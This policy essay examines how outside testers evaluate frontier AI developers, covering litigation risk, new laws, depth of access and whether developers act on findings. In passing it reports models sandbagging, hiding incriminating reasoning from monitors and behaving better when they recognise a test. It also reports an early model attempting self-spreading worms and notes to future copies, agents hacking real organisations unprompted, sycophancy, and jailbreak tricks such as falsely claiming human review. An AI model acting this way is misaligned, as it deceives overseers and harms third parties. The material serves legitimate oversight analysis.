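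Two data-breach cases show when a company can withhold an investigation's findings in court. In 2020 a judge made the bank Capital One hand over a security firm's report on a breach, even though the bank's lawyers had formally commissioned it. The bank already had a contract with the firm for similar work, and it had shared the report with about 50 employees and four regulators. In 2015 a judge let the retailer Target withhold most of the material from an investigation meant to help its lawyers. Target had run a separate investigation for ordinary business purposes.

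A developer could copy Target and have its lawyers commission a confidential test, but it could hardly earn public trust from findings it keeps secret.

Companies have also sought a legal privilege for honest self-criticism. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court for California and its neighbours refused to apply one to a cruise line's routine safety reviews, partly because companies have plenty of other reasons to conduct such reviews.

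Once a report reaches the court, the injured person can more easily use it to prove that the developer was warned than to prove that the warning was right. To prove the warning was right, they would usually need the tester or another expert to testify. Federal courts make an exception for findings from some official investigations, which might cover a report by a government institute.

People can sometimes get a government tester's findings without suing anyone. The US Freedom of Information Act covers CAISSI, formerly CAISI, because it belongs to the Commerce Department. The government can withhold classified material, internal deliberations and confidential business information from companies. Results that its own staff produced less clearly belong in the last category, although they may reveal a company's secrets. The Act doesn't cover White House offices whose only job is to advise the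 president. CAISSI's staff have been asked to report to another office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If that office is one of those the Act doesn't cover, findings that end up there would be harder to get.

Britain's Freedom of Information Act covers AISI in a similar way, with exceptions for confidential, commercial and security matters. METR and Apollo aren't public bodies, so neither law covers them.

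Discovery matters less if testers publish what they find. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later, according to Reuters. If the companies keep to this, people could read the main findings before deciding whether to sue.

### What the new laws add

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that will put more of developers' safety work on record. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving the government ways to check them. The table shows what each law adds to the record and also covers the European Union's new rules on defective products.

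| Law | Takes effect | What it adds to the record |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Safety frameworks, summaries of risk tests, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | For products first sold after 9 December 2026 | Evidence that courts order companies to disclose |

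Under SB 53, a large developer must state in its report on a new model how far outside evaluators were involved. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own safety framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports this use of mandatory transparency to hold developers to their commitments. Only the state's attorney general can seek the fine, and the money doesn't go to victims, but a victim might use the breach as evidence of negligence. SB 53 also exempts the incident reports from California's public records law.

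*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) calls SB 315 the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. From 2028, developers covered by the law will have an outsider's written assessment in their files even if they turn away every voluntary tester, so it will be harder for them to stay ignorant.

The European directive goes further in that a company can be liable even if it wasn't careless. It counts software, including AI, as a product. If an injured person presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court will presume the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

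The directive generally excuses a company if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. A tester's report describing the defect would defeat that defence. A developer in Europe therefore gains less by avoiding tests, because it can be liable for defects it didn't know about if someone could have found them.

### The lawsuits so far

The best-known case against a frontier developer is *Raine v. OpenAI*, brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* includes claims of defective design, failure to warn and negligence. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT hadn't caused Adam's death and had told him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). A California judge has since grouped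 the case with 11 others as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

Several of these suits accuse OpenAI of rushing its safety tests. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a separate case, alleges that the company squeezed months of testing for GPT-4o into one week, and that chief executive Sam Altman overruled the safety team to do it. The complaint quotes an employee as saying that staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. Eight state attorneys general made similar allegations on 14 October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Their main charge is that OpenAI said its products were safe when they weren't, which gives developers a reason to be careful about how favorably they describe outside testing.

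These are allegations, and they rely heavily on insiders rather than outside testers. This may be partly because testers such as AISI and CAISI have concentrated on hacking and weapons, while many of the suits concern suicide, violence or delusions. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, wrote that failure-to-warn claims depend on the specific risks a company knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*. A report about ransomware would do very little to support the Raine family's case, but it could be central if the victim of an AI-assisted hack sued.

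On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Much of their evidence comes from the companies' leaders. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophe.

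These statements show that the leaders took the danger seriously, but the statements are much vaguer than a test report. Ford's managers knew that a particular tank burst at a particular speed, whereas Amodei's estimate doesn't identify a flaw in any model. California's unfair competition law also requires the nonprofits, as private plaintiffs, to show that they lost money or property. The suit seems unlikely to stop AI development, though it could lead companies to discuss danger less openly.

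### When the test itself does harm

Testing can also hurt people directly, but AISI knew of no real-world harm from its test agents' attacks on real people in July 2026, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. Nobody therefore had an obvious claim for damages.

If the agents had done damage, AISI would have been the natural target for a lawsuit because it had disabled safeguards and given the agents internet access. British law lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence. The developer might have shared the blame if it had known that its model tended to overstep and hadn't told the testers.

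CAISI would be harder to sue than a private company such as Irregular, because Americans can't sue the federal government over employees' decisions that involve policy judgement, and that might cover the design of a test. Irregular would usually have no such protection. Its contract could require the developer to pay for any damage, but the victim could still sue Irregular. Criminal charges against any of these testers seem unlikely, because hacking laws generally require intent to break in.

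A developer can also be sued over its own tests. Bernard and Hendrix report that Iowa's suit against OpenAI includes a separate claim about how the company tested autonomous agents.

### Who has most to fear from a warning?

Accepting legal risk looks like a promising costly signal, because a developer that intends to fix the problems testers find has much less to fear from their written warnings than one that doesn't.

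Suppose a model has a flaw that would cost $40 million to repair, mostly through delay. If the developer leaves the flaw in, it has a 10% chance of having to pay victims $100 million. If it had been warned, it would also owe punitive damages. In Grimshaw's case, these ended up at about 1.4 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court has suggested that they can rarely exceed about nine times the compensation.

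| What the developer does | Repair | Expected damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids testing and never finds the flaw | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Accepts testing and repairs the flaw | $40 million | $0 | $40 million |
| Accepts testing and ignores the flaw, with punitive damages of 1.4 times | $0 | $24 million | $24 million |
| Accepts testing and ignores the flaw, with punitive damages of nine times | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |

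A committed developer would have looked for the flaw and repaired it anyway, so outside testing adds almost nothing to its costs. An uncommitted developer would rather not know about the flaw. If punitive damages are low, it will accept the legal risk and ignore the flaw, so testing raises its costs by $14 million. If they are high, it will repair the flaw, and testing raises its costs by $30 million.

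So the burden does fall mainly on the uncommitted developer, as a costly signal requires. But that developer can always avoid the extra damages by repairing the flaw, so this part of the cost of testing can't exceed the cost of the repair. If a reputation for safety is worth more than that, both kinds of developer will accept testing and outsiders won't be able to tell them apart. The threat of a lawsuit may therefore do more to make careless developers repair flaws than to reveal which developers are careless.

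The table also shows why lawyers might advise every developer to avoid the test. Avoiding it is the cheapest option for a company that counts only its own money, and a cautious lawyer might recommend the same to a committed developer because not knowing about a flaw can be useful in court. In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument was about one user's plans, but a developer could try a similar argument about a flaw.

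Advising a developer to refuse outside testing is risky, though. A company can be negligent for failing to discover a danger, and a jury may be suspicious of one that refused a test its rivals had accepted. Developers also run many tests themselves, so their files may contain warnings anyway. A shrewder lawyer would allow the tests but keep their scope narrow and ask for bad news by phone rather than in writing. Outsiders would find that much harder to notice than a refusal.

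### Proposals for legal protection

Some reformers want to change the law so that developers and testers face less legal risk when they look for problems. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress that was introduced in July 2026, deals with independent evaluation and is cited in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection, or "safe harbors", for good-faith safety research and auditing. Testers would have to follow established best practices to qualify, and the protection shouldn't leave victims with nobody to sue.

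Another option is to keep test reports out of court. American law already bars the National Transportation Safety Board's final reports on plane crashes from being used in suits for damages. A similar rule for AI might make testers and developers franker with each other. But it would help careless developers most, since careful ones would often want to show their reports to the jury.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes legal protection for developers that submit to oversight by private bodies. The protection would cover only harm caused by users who misuse a model. If a model escaped from the developer's own systems and hurt someone, the victim could still sue. The preferred version is complete protection from misuse claims, but the paper also offers a weaker one, in which courts would presume the developer wasn't liable unless the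 victim proved otherwise.

In the ransomware example, complete protection would mean the patient loses even if the developer had read and ignored the tester's warning, as long as the developer still qualified for the scheme. Under the weaker version, the patient could use the warning to overcome the presumption, so a developer that ignored its testers would still risk liability.

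## Does deeper access show more commitment?

Depth of access means how much time, information and internal data outside testers get, and how many versions of the model. A developer that gives testers very little can keep delays, leaks, bad press and legal risk small. One that gives more usually faces more of all four, so depth might be a better sign of its commitment than the mere fact that somebody tested its model.

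### What each kind of access can reveal

The shallowest access lets a tester send requests and read the answers, much as a customer does. With it, a tester can find dangerous answers that the model gives readily and some of the tricks that get past its safeguards. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that this access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Charnock and colleagues, including Casper, cite that work for the finding that such tests don't reliably detect jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that change how a model behaves).

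Models have also become better at recognising tests. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it tentative. If the result holds up, a tester who sees only good answers can't tell whether the model behaves well or has recognised the test.

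**Reasoning text** helps with this, because the model may write that it suspects a test or that it is refusing a task it could do. AISI needed this text to show that Mythos 5 was inventing bad justifications for attacking real people. But reasoning text is becoming less useful. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and is less likely to write anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests undetected. A developer that gives testers the same reasoning text every year may therefore be giving them less useful evidence each time.

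With a safeguards-off version, testers can see what a criminal could do after getting past the refusals and filters. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. A tester who had only Fable would learn a lot about those safeguards and much less about the underlying model.

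**Fine-tuning** means training the model a little more, here on examples the tester chooses. It can bring out harmful abilities that the model doesn't normally show. This matters most if customers will also be able to fine-tune the model, since they could do the same.

**Internal activations** are the numbers a model computes while it works. Testers can search them for patterns linked to lying or to recognising a test, even when the model writes nothing about either. Anthropic used this method to produce its 43% figure for how often test awareness shaped Mythos 5.2's choices, as cheema explains. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10, with 6 or more counting towards the 43%. An outsider without access to the internals can't check that figure. A tester who also had the weights could run and alter the model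 freely, but in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside tester who had tried full access to a closed model's internals.

**Training information** helps testers decide where to look. If a developer discloses how much material on viruses got past its data filters, a biology tester knows what to ask about first. Testers can also use the company's own test results to check whether it published only the flattering ones. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results, but METR would have learned much more by reading those results.

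Staff interviews can show whether a company follows its written policies. A safety framework might require a committee to approve each launch, but only people who were there can say whether the committee had time to read the test results.

More time lets testers build new tests and repeat ones that failed. Charnock and colleagues write that three weeks or less is usually too short for either. Testers with little time may also be unable to test the final version, which matters most. After AISI found a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own tests confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

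**Computing power** lets testers run a model enough times to find rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, 50 runs give a tester about a 40% chance of seeing it at least once, and 500 runs give about a 99% chance. METR found o3 cheating in 1–2% of attempts, so a tester limited to a few runs could easily have missed it.

### Two scales for measuring depth

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't specify what this means in practice. It describes three standards that appropriate access might meet, and Charnock and colleagues propose an access level to match each one.

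| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, reasoning text, safeguards-off versions and snapshots from training | Outline of training data and internal tests, more detail on safeguards | At least 20 working days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, word probabilities and the safety filters' responses | Also the model's tools and settings, and how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 working days | "The state of the art" |
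| AL3 | Also full access to internal activations and safety filters | Also detailed training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 working days | "More innovative" |

The 20 working days come from the Code, which treats that as enough time for most evaluations. The researchers matched levels to standards based on their own reading of the Code, and they accept that others could read it differently. They also warn that meeting the "best practice" standard isn't necessarily enough to comply.

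Some testers have had less access than even AL1 provides. Apollo and AISI got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given outsiders more than 20 working days of access. GPT-5.6's private testers started about 25 working days before its full release, so access periods may be getting longer.

Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach", and developers have already provided parts of it, including fine-tuning and word probabilities. A large developer could still have good reasons to stop at AL1, but it would struggle to claim that AL2 is impossible.

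Brundage and colleagues use a different scale, which rates how confident auditors can be in their conclusions. Audits at higher levels cover the whole company, because a test of one product can miss a riskier model that the company uses internally. The costs below are rough estimates that they call highly uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors could find | What they could still miss | Cost |
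|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, obvious gaps in safety measures | Anything the company hides | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Sloppy safety work, selective reporting of results | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
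| AAL-4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Only AAL-1 was achievable when the paper came out in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it, and that the two highest levels might follow in 2027. Some of the paper's authors work for METR and Apollo, which could gain business if deeper audits became normal, but the paper's account of what shallow audits miss is still persuasive.

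The two scales don't line up exactly. For example, an AAL-1 audit includes the model's raw scores for each possible next word, which Charnock and colleagues don't expect until AL2.

### Who got what in 2026

Ranking developers on either scale requires knowing what access their testers had. For Anthropic's latest model, the contents list in Mowshowitz's review of the system card includes a METR report and a section on AISI's testing. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes three sets of hacking tests. In one set, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* also gives findings from AISI and Apollo.

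The table also includes GPT-5.6, which is older but better documented. A dash marks missing information and doesn't mean the developer refused access or kept the detail secret.

| Developer and model | Outside testers | What they had | How long | Refused or left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR, AISI | — | — | — |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI | Use of the model in a practice network | — | — |
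| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | AISI, Apollo, Irregular | AISI had reasoning text and no hacking filters for its October study | — | — |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | METR, AISI, CAISI, SecureBio, four private organisations | SecureBio had two early versions and one with reduced safeguards | The private organisations started 36 days before full release | The July system card doesn't mention CAISI |
| Google DeepMind, latest model | CAISI has an agreement | — | — | — |
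| Microsoft, latest model | CAISI has an agreement | — | — | — |
| xAI, latest model | CAISI has an agreement | — | — | — |
| Meta, latest model | — | — | — | Reportedly gave the US government no early access as of June |

NIST doesn't say which developers give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The clearest refusal of the year involved Anthropic's previous model, Mythos 5.1, which AISI didn't get access to before release.

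The table doesn't provide enough information to rank the developers. OpenAI's rows are the most complete, but fuller public reporting could explain that as easily as deeper access. Anthropic's arrangement with METR, which it calls "employee-like access", sounds deeper than anything in the table, but it covers work inside the company and isn't tied to one model.

### Three days or six weeks?

Two hypothetical developers are each about to launch a model with one serious flaw. The first gives a tester three working days with the ordinary version. The second gives the same tester 30 working days with a version that has its safeguards turned off, along with the model's reasoning text, internal test results and details of how it trained the model.

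Some flaws are out of reach however long the tester works. Say that queries alone could reveal 50% of serious flaws and the deeper access could reveal 90%. If a flaw is within reach, the tester has a 5% chance of finding it on each working day. After *d* days:

chance of finding the flaw = share within reach × (1 − 0.95^*d*)

| | 3 working days | 30 working days |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | 7% | 39% |
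| Safeguards-off version and internal information | 13% | 71% |

So the second developer's tester is about ten times as likely to find the flaw. The inputs are invented, but the table illustrates a point Charnock and colleagues also make, that extra information is worth little to testers who don't have time to use it. In this example, more time with queries alone helps a lot but can never raise the chance of finding the flaw above 50%.

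Outsiders would learn almost nothing from a clean result in the three-day test, since the tester would miss the flaw 93% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that seeing no failures in the company's own alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

The four costs also rise as access deepens, though by very different amounts. The dollar figures use the earlier estimates for OpenAI, under which a day's delay costs about $14 million.

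| Cost | Three days of queries | Six weeks of deeper access |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About $41 million if the launch waits | About $580 million if the launch waits, far less if testers work while the developer finishes the model |
| Secrecy | Close to nothing, since the tester learns little beyond the launch date and the model's strengths | About $12 million, for a 1% chance that the tester leaks a training method |
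| Reputation | Small, because the tester rarely finds anything | About ten times as high, if the tester can publish |
| Legal exposure | A written warning is unlikely | A written warning is likely, which mostly hurts a developer that ignores it |

The cost to reputation is the one most likely to separate committed developers from uncommitted ones. Suppose 80% of careless developers' models have a serious flaw, compared with 20% of careful developers' models. As before, a reputation for commitment is worth 100 and each published flaw does 200 worth of damage. If testers publish everything they find, the expected damage is:

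| | Careless developer | Careful developer |
|---|---|---|
| Three days of queries | 80% × 7% × 200 ≈ 11 | 20% × 7% × 200 ≈ 3 |
| Six weeks of deeper access | 80% × 71% × 200 ≈ 113 | 20% × 71% × 200 ≈ 28 |

Both developers would accept the three-day test. Only the careful one would accept the six-week test, as long as its other costs came to less than 72. Accepting deeper access could therefore distinguish the careful developer from the careless one, which accepting a short test can't do. But deeper access can't replace publication, because if testers published only half of what they found, the careless developer's expected damage would fall to about 57 and it might accept the six-week test too.

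### The case for ranking developers by depth

A company can quickly sign an agreement and then do very little. It is much harder for a company to falsely claim that it gave testers six weeks and a version of the model with safeguards turned off, because the testers know what they received. If their contracts let them describe their access, they can contradict a system card that exaggerates it.

The depth of access can also vary by degrees, and the steps between AL1 and AL3 give developers several chances to go further than a less committed rival would.

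The best argument for deeper access is that it gives outsiders evidence about the company. Most tests measure a model, so outsiders have to guess what they can infer from the results about the company that built it. Interviews and decision records are more direct evidence. For example, Brundage and colleagues say an AAL-2 auditor might conclude that a company followed its own release procedure for a particular launch. If following the procedure delayed a profitable launch, the developer has shown some commitment, whether or not the audit was expensive.

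### The case against

Outsiders often don't know how deep the access was. Brundage and colleagues reviewed the field as of December 2025 and found that most outside evaluations took place under confidential contracts. System cards sometimes left out the testers' names. A developer gets little credit for giving generous access if readers can't distinguish it from three days of queries.

A developer can also give testers deep access to the wrong system. Large companies run many models at once and keep changing their filters, tools and settings. Testers might spend months testing a safe product while a riskier one goes unexamined. AAL-2 auditors would at least check that the model they tested matches the one on sale, but they could still miss a system that nobody told them about.

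What testers find also depends on their skill. peralice showed that a tester can find something important with just a customer's access and a good idea, while an inexperienced tester might learn very little from a model's activations. An uncommitted developer could exploit this by offering deep access to a tester it expects to find nothing.

Poor security at the tester gives even a committed developer a reason to withhold deeper access. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular for its models' break-ins at real organisations, and found three such incidents across 141,006 test runs. Although that is a tiny fraction, a developer that worries about harm to strangers should then be more reluctant than a careless one to give testers a model without safeguards. This reason weakens as testers tighten their security, as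 AISI has done since its own incident.

Some developers give deep access for reasons unrelated to safety. The Chinese developer Z.ai lets anyone download GLM-5.2's weights, so any tester with enough computing power can fine-tune the model, remove its safeguards or study its activations. That is deeper access than any closed developer is known to offer, but it comes after release, when testers can no longer prevent harm by finding a flaw. Z.ai may offer it simply to get more people to use its model.

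The same level of access also shows less commitment from a richer developer. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost OpenAI about ten minutes' revenue, while a small start-up might have to do without an engineer or two to pay for it.

Governments can also increase or reduce the depth of access. eWeek notes that AISI was able to test Mythos 5 even though a US government review had limited that model to selected American organisations. AISI did not get early access to Mythos 5.1, reportedly because of a White House request, so the change does not show that Anthropic's commitment had dropped between the two models. CAISI may likewise get versions with safeguards off partly because developers want to stay on good terms with the government.

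Deep access is therefore better evidence of commitment when the tester is skilled, secure and free to publish, but has no power over the developer. METR can't delay a launch or award a government contract, so a developer that opens its internal records to METR has fewer selfish reasons to do so than one that opens them to CAISI.

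## Does testing count if the developer need not act on the results?

A developer can give testers six weeks, its internal records and a version of the model without safeguards, read their report, and launch the next morning without changing anything. The testers can complain, but they can't stop the launch.

In Fearon's terms, this access is a sunk cost, because the developer spends staff time and perhaps gives up some secrecy, and it recovers neither whatever it decides about the launch. Access ties the developer's hands only if launching despite a bad result would do it further harm, such as the embarrassment of breaking a public promise. Being willing to give up a launch over the result is much closer to real commitment than agreeing to a test, which a company might do only for appearances.

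### What developers have promised

A developer can promise to let outsiders test its models, to consider what they find, to publish a response, or to hold back a launch. The table shows which of these promises the main documents contain. The rows for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe frameworks from 2025.

| Document | Test with outsiders | Consider the results | Publish a response | Hold back a launch |
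|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | "As appropriate" | "As appropriate" | No, but companies must explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | If the company can't keep risks below its own limits |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "As appropriate", plus outside review of some risk reports | Leaders receive "any available external feedback" | No, but reviewers publish their own comments | Only in some competitive situations |
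| OpenAI, 2025 | When OpenAI thinks a launch warrants it | As part of the evidence | No | Until OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" the risks |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | The company's choice | No specific duty | No | Until an internal body approves the safety case |
| Meta, 2025 | The company's choice | No specific duty | No | If Meta rates the remaining risk as high or critical |
| xAI, 2025 | The company's choice | No specific duty | No | If the model misses xAI's own benchmark limits |

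Every row includes some promise to hold back a launch. The companies at Seoul, for instance, promised not to develop or deploy systems if they couldn't sufficiently reduce the risks, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. But in each case the company itself judges whether it has met the condition, and an outside tester's finding has no automatic effect. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal leaders recommends safeguards and top management makes the final decision. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside tests as "helping to inform" the company's launch decisions.

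Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires an outside review of a risk report if the report covers models that could automate AI research and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge it. The reviewer sees almost everything, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments, including any disagreements, within 30 days. But the reviewer gets the report at roughly the same time as the board, after the chief executive has approved it. Anthropic also publishes these reports every three to six months, not with each new model. A reviewer could therefore publish damning comments about a model that customers had already been using for weeks.

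*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it clearly leads the race to build a model that could automate AI research, or when all its serious competitors also have strong protections. It reasons that if careful companies pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace.

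That is a reasonable argument, and Anthropic says it is still free to pause whenever it sees fit. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. A promise constrains a company only weakly if the company can replace it by publishing a new version. OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

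### Findings that led to changes

Developers often act on what testers find. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse the web and use software for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent could have taken over the computer it was working on and posed as the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on ways around the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI strengthened its filters in response.

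Anthropic described similar work the same month. CAISI and AISI had attacked the filters that stop its Claude models from helping with biological weapons. Anthropic patched the simple tricks they found, such as falsely telling the system that a human had already reviewed the request. One universal jailbreak was serious enough that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead. It didn't publish a repair time to compare with OpenAI's one day.

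These repairs made the products safer, but they are weak evidence of commitment. Any company would fix a flaw that let strangers take over its customers' accounts, and a repair that takes a day requires almost no sacrifice. CAISI also found the ChatGPT Agent flaws after the product was on sale, so OpenAI didn't have to choose between fixing them and launching on time.

Apollo advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, even for use inside the company. In Apollo's tests, that version used strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. It tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo gave this advice even though it thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

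Anthropic blamed much of this behaviour on a training problem that had left the early version too willing to follow harmful instructions. It said it had largely fixed the problem, and it released the model in May 2025. Anthropic published Apollo's results for the early version, so outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's claim that the final version was better. Anthropic was also still training the model when Apollo tested it, and might have made the same changes without Apollo's advice. It still deserves some credit for publishing advice it could have kept private.

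### Launches with problems outstanding

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o because automated tests and user trials had looked good, even though some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. The updated model flattered people and went along with harmful ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company later admitted that releasing it was the wrong decision, and promised to block future launches over this kind of doubt even when the metrics looked good. These were OpenAI's own testers, but a developer could easily disregard outside testers' doubts too if no rule requires it to consider them.

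The cases involving outside testers are harder to judge. AISI couldn't confirm that OpenAI had fixed the problem AISI found in GPT-5.5, and AISI was still finding jailbreaks when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra after AISI found in pre-release tests that the model overstepped its task more often than two of its predecessors.

None of this proves that OpenAI ignored its testers. It fixed many of the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks, and since no known filter stops every jailbreak, a company that waited for a perfect result might never launch anything. But unless a company explains its decision to launch, outsiders can't tell whether it carefully accepted a small remaining risk or carelessly accepted a large one.

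### Is a test before launch already too late?

Testing just before launch may also come too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues that testing before sale suits products that mainly endanger their users. A powerful AI model can do harm while only its developer has it. Thieves might steal the weights, employees might misuse the model in secret, or the model might pursue unintended goals, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. If a company has used a model internally for three months, a test two weeks before launch comes after most of that risk.

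METR wanted developers to keep pre-deployment testing, which it called probably necessary but insufficient. It also wanted them to test models before widespread internal use at the latest, forecast a model's capabilities before training it, improve security, and publish their rules for handling unreleased models.

This argument became much stronger in the summer of 2026, when autonomous systems at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model couldn't have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

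According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. OpenAI took these steps in response to an accident and its own early evidence about Astra's hacking abilities, not an outside tester's report. The steps are better evidence of commitment than hosting a tester would be, though even an uncommitted company might have slowed down after such a public incident.

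If METR is right, a duty to act on results has to cover training and internal use as well as launches. OpenAI's framework does this for models it rates "Critical", requiring safeguards during development even if the company doesn't plan to release them. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was its first model at that level.

Outsiders can check such safeguards only if the company gives them access. Anthropic has given METR access, and METR's November report covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own model development. An ordinary pre-launch test would not have covered this. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the report raised concerns about how close companies are to AI that builds better AI.

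OpenAI announced its own arrangement on 16 November, with four organisations:

- Apollo has six people inside the company for four months, looking for models that work against their developers' controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) so far.
- Transluce, a research group, has six weeks to judge whether OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
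- Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will help monitor training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Sam Altman promised outsiders "employee-like access" in September, and critics say the arrangement falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

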